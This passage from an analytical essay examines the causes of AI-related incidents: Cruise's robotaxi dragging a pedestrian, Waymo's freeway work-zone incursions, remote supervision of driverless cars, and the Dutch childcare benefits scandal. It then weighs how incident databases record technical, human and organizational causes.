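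The percentages divide legal responsibility, and another jury might have divided it differently. They do not rank the causes, which formal analyses of Tempe could not do either. They do show that a court can hold a distracted driver and a manufacturer responsible for the same death, which no court did in the Tempe case.

### The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver had hit her first, knocking her into the taxi's path, and then fled. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by a law firm and one by technical experts.

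| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane; the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan conflict, but the software does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
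| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The software's errors resemble those in Tempe. It had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute but did not use that information to anticipate danger, and it lost track of her after the Nissan hit her. The technical report found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, but it found that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

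Cruise's staff thought it unreasonable to expect such quick tracking, and one called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". That defense has some merit for the first impact, since few engineers would plan for a pedestrian thrown sideways off another car, but it is much weaker for the dragging. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to stop at the roadside, which the industry calls reaching a minimal risk condition. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. The car stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The technical report acknowledged that an alert human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

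Koopman traces part of the harm to decisions that Cruise made before that night. It had removed the safety supervisor from its cars, in his view too early, although the cars had repeatedly gotten in the way of emergency crews. It also let a car move again after a collision without human approval. Koopman suspects that public anger about stalled robotaxis blocking streets encouraged this design, though he offers no document to prove it. If he is right, Cruise accepted a rarer danger to avoid a common nuisance, as Uber did when it delayed its brakes and Tesla did when it filtered its radar.

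Cruise's best-known failings came after the injury. The company first classified the crash as minor. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time managers met regulators and journalists the next day, but the company did not volunteer it. Its first two reports to NHTSA also left it out. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in briefing regulators left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24 percent.

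All of this happened after the pedestrian was injured, so it should not be counted among the causes of those injuries. It is still evidence about the company's habits, and similar habits might have affected earlier decisions.

### Waymo's work zones

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is a more mature case. By the company's own figures, its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 95 percent fewer serious ones, on trips with nobody at the wheel (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

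The company nevertheless had repeated problems in 2026. In May it recalled its cars because they could drive into flooded areas, and about two weeks later it suspended freeway rides because of how the cars handled construction zones (SFist (2026)). In June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones.

Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

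On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reported. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, affecting five of its markets (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The technical fault was that the cars did not reliably recognize or respond to closed lanes. The organizational part is harder to judge. The DMV said that earlier corrections had not solved the problem, so Waymo resumed service with a fix that did not work well enough. Its managers may have tested that fix poorly, or they may have tested it thoroughly before the cars encountered work zones unlike those in the tests. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated", while the DMV described "recurrent incursions". Neither description shows who approved the return to freeways,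 or on what evidence.

Waymo said that there were no collisions or injuries on Route 101. If its injury figure is right, its cars have about 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have over the same distance. But an average over all driverless miles can hide a weakness in one setting, and a car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed could kill the people working there.

### Who supervises an empty car?

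Neither the Cruise robotaxi nor the Waymo cars had a person in the driver's seat. People elsewhere were involved in both cases, but their powers differed from a driver's.

Cruise employed contractors in Arizona, several hundred miles away, to help its cars remotely, but they did not watch each car continuously. They connected to the robotaxi within five seconds of the impact, saw the pedestrian on its hood and heard the bumps. By then the car was already pulling over, because it had stayed still for only a twentieth of a second after stopping. The contractors therefore had no chance to keep it stopped, whereas Vasquez had the controls in front of her but was not looking.

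The contractors were also poorly connected to the rest of the company. Cruise's managers did not establish that the car had dragged the pedestrian until about 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the contractors had seen it. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash, and the crews who arrived had to ask the remote staff to keep the car still.

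A stranger also stepped in on Interstate 280, where a police officer swerved in front of the Waymo to force it to slow down. In 2018, slowing the car would have been a safety operator's job. According to SFist, a passenger had posted a video in May of a frightening ride through a construction zone. Nobody had hired or trained these people to supervise a robotaxi, and a company cannot count on such people being there.

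Companies train their remote staff. Waymo's application to test driverless cars in California describes a course for "fleet response specialists" with emergency procedures, supervised practice and a final assessment. California's 2026 rules also set standards for remote staff, as Sierra Daily News reported, and require companies to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds (California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). But faster answers would not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, which was over in less than nine seconds. It would have been prevented by a rule that the car stay stopped after any collision until a person had looked.

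Koopman argues that a supervisor in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact too. The claim about the dragging is stronger, because a person who has just felt the car hit someone does not need to be vigilant to know that something is wrong. Before the impact, a supervisor would have had about five seconds to notice the pedestrian stranded in the next lane, and complacency makes people bad at noticing a rare hazard in time. Vasquez missed Herzberg in about the same time.

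Waymo has put people back in the driver's seat for its freeway tests while its freeway passenger service is suspended. Human supervision can therefore return when a company or a regulator loses confidence in the software.

Removing the driver also changes how investigators classify an incident. They record a human failure when an operator in the car looks away, but are more likely to blame the company's design or staffing when remote staff connect too late. As driverless cars spread, the share of accidents attributed to human supervisors will probably fall even if people get no better at supervising machines. Someone tracking causes over time could easily mistake this decline for better supervision.

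### A case without a vehicle

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a useful comparison because nobody needed to react within seconds. Authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deeply into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. According to Dobbe, the country's data protection authority concluded in 2020 that a risk classification system had played a part.

Dobbe finds failures in every layer. The algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. Officials based decisions on the results, and the surrounding system had no safeguard to catch families wrongly labeled as fraudulent and no model of how the label would affect them. He argues that proper legal protection would have given people a way to dispute the label.

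Earlier that year a court in The Hague had ruled against SyRI, another government tool, which built risk profiles to detect benefit and tax fraud. The court objected to the law authorizing SyRI, which did not say what facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk. That was a failure by legislators, and more accurate software would not have fixed it.

These cases extend the pattern beyond cars, but the role of technology is less certain than in the crashes. Dobbe wrote while inquiries into the scandal were still under way, and he chose the scandal to illustrate a theory used to look for causes throughout a system. He does not estimate how many of the false accusations came from the software. A government determined to pursue fraud harshly could have ruined many of the same families using paper files instead of software.

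### Counting causes across incidents

A handful of famous cases is a poor sample of AI incidents. Databases contain many more, and researchers can label the causes of each incident and count the labels. The counts depend heavily on who does the labeling and what the records contain.

Work by Shoker and colleagues illustrates the first problem. They examined dozens of incidents involving automated driving features, most of them still under investigation, and listed potential causes for seven well-documented ones. By the author's count, the list has 17 causes, all concerning equipment or software, such as a truck that the system detected too late or an uncalibrated camera. No entry mentions a driver's inattention, although a human driver was supposed to be watching the road in at least six of the seven cars.

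The list gives four technical causes for the Williston crash. The NTSB, whose findings Shoker and colleagues cite, named two human failures as the probable cause and mentioned the technology only as a contributing factor.

The labels are also debatable. Seven of the 17 causes could just as well count as choices by an engineer, manager or technician, including Uber's decision to disable emergency braking and Tesla's rule to ignore radar data unless camera data matched it. Moving those seven to another category would reduce the technical share from 100 percent to 59 percent.

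Shoker and colleagues were proposing a new software design, which gave them a reason to concentrate on technology. They suspect that AI systems take too long because they try to identify an object fully when a rough answer would do. As evidence, they say that no report mentions a system returning an "indeterminate" classification. The Tempe crash contradicts this, because Uber's software repeatedly labeled Herzberg "other" and kept producing wrong predictions on time.

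The list also cannot show a trend. Six of the incidents date from 2016 to 2018 and one from 2022, and four of the seven cars are Teslas.

Incident databases rely mainly on news reports, and the Cruise crash shows how much this can affect what they record. The day after the crash, Cruise showed journalists a video that ended at the moment of impact. A researcher labeling the incident from that day's news would have recorded a hit-and-run driver and a robotaxi that braked hard. By late October, the main story was Cruise's failure to tell regulators about the dragging. Outsiders could not see the prediction errors and the gap between contractors and managers until Cruise's reports came out in January 2024.

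The accepted explanation for the Tempe crash changed in a similar way over twenty months, from an unavoidable accident to a distracted operator to a careless company. Few incidents get an investigation that long, so an incident database will often keep the first explanation.

Even a long investigation covers only what its sponsors ask about. Cruise's law firm concentrated on the company's dealings with regulators and found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise's technical experts found errors in tracking and prediction. Neither report's scope included safety engineering practices, although these are the most likely link between the two sets of failures. Koopman, who had to infer that link, advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

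Companies also control much of the evidence. After Williston, only Tesla could retrieve and interpret the car's data, and the NTSB warned that nobody could check such data independently. In the Key Largo case, Tesla repeatedly denied having certain crash data until an expert hired by the victims' side found it. Tesla said this was an honest mistake. Facts about an organization are even harder to get, because they are in emails, staffing plans and people's memories rather than at the crash scene.

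These limits distort the record in two directions. Press-based databases probably undercount organizational causes because early news stories focus on a machine or a driver. Famous cases probably make these causes look more common than they are, since long investigations have the time and legal powers to find management failures. If organizational causes became more common in a database over the years, the reason might only be that investigations had become more thorough.

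### Which view do these cases support?

The table gives the author's reading of each case. It leaves out anything that happened after the harm.

| Case | Technology | Human supervision | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Did not detect a crossing truck | Driver not watching | Allowed use on unsuitable roads; weak check on attention |
| Key Largo, 2019 | Did not stop at an intersection; Tesla says the driver had overridden it | Driver reaching for a phone | Same gaps, according to the victims' lawyer |
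| Cruise, 2023 | Lost track of a pedestrian, then drove on with her underneath | Remote staff connected too late | No supervisor in the car; no human approval before moving |
| Waymo freeways, 2026 | Entered closed lanes | Nobody in the car; a police driver intervened once | Resumed service with an inadequate fix; reasons unknown |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Discriminatory risk classification | Officials acted on it | No safeguard or effective way to object |

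The strict progression view, which expects mainly technical accidents at first, fits these cases poorly. The Williston crash happened less than two years before Tempe, and the NTSB placed two people's inattention or carelessness ahead of the software as causes. Waymo has by far the best safety record of the four companies, yet its problems in 2026 look more technical than those of the other three.

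That comparison is limited because the companies do different things, and nobody has followed one of them from first prototype to mature product. A fall in the number of crashes, such as Waymo reports, also does not show the mix of causes in those that remain. Better software could equally reduce the harm from technical, human and organizational failures, since each usually does harm only when the software makes a mistake.

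The simultaneity view fits better, because all five cases combine a technical limitation with a questionable decision by an organization. The evidence of a questionable decision is strong for Cruise and the Dutch government, fair for Tesla and thin for Waymo. All five cases became well known partly because someone accused an organization of a serious failure, so this sample may leave out cases in which a well-run company had bad luck.

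Human supervision varies the most across these incidents, and its role depends less on the age of the technology than on where the company put its human backup. Tesla relied on the car's owner, Uber on an employee in the car, and Cruise on remote contractors who could watch, although the car could act without their input. The two Tesla drivers and the Uber operator stopped watching the road, while Cruise's remote staff found out too late. A company that moves its human backup from the car to a control room should therefore expect a different kind of human failure, however mature its software is.
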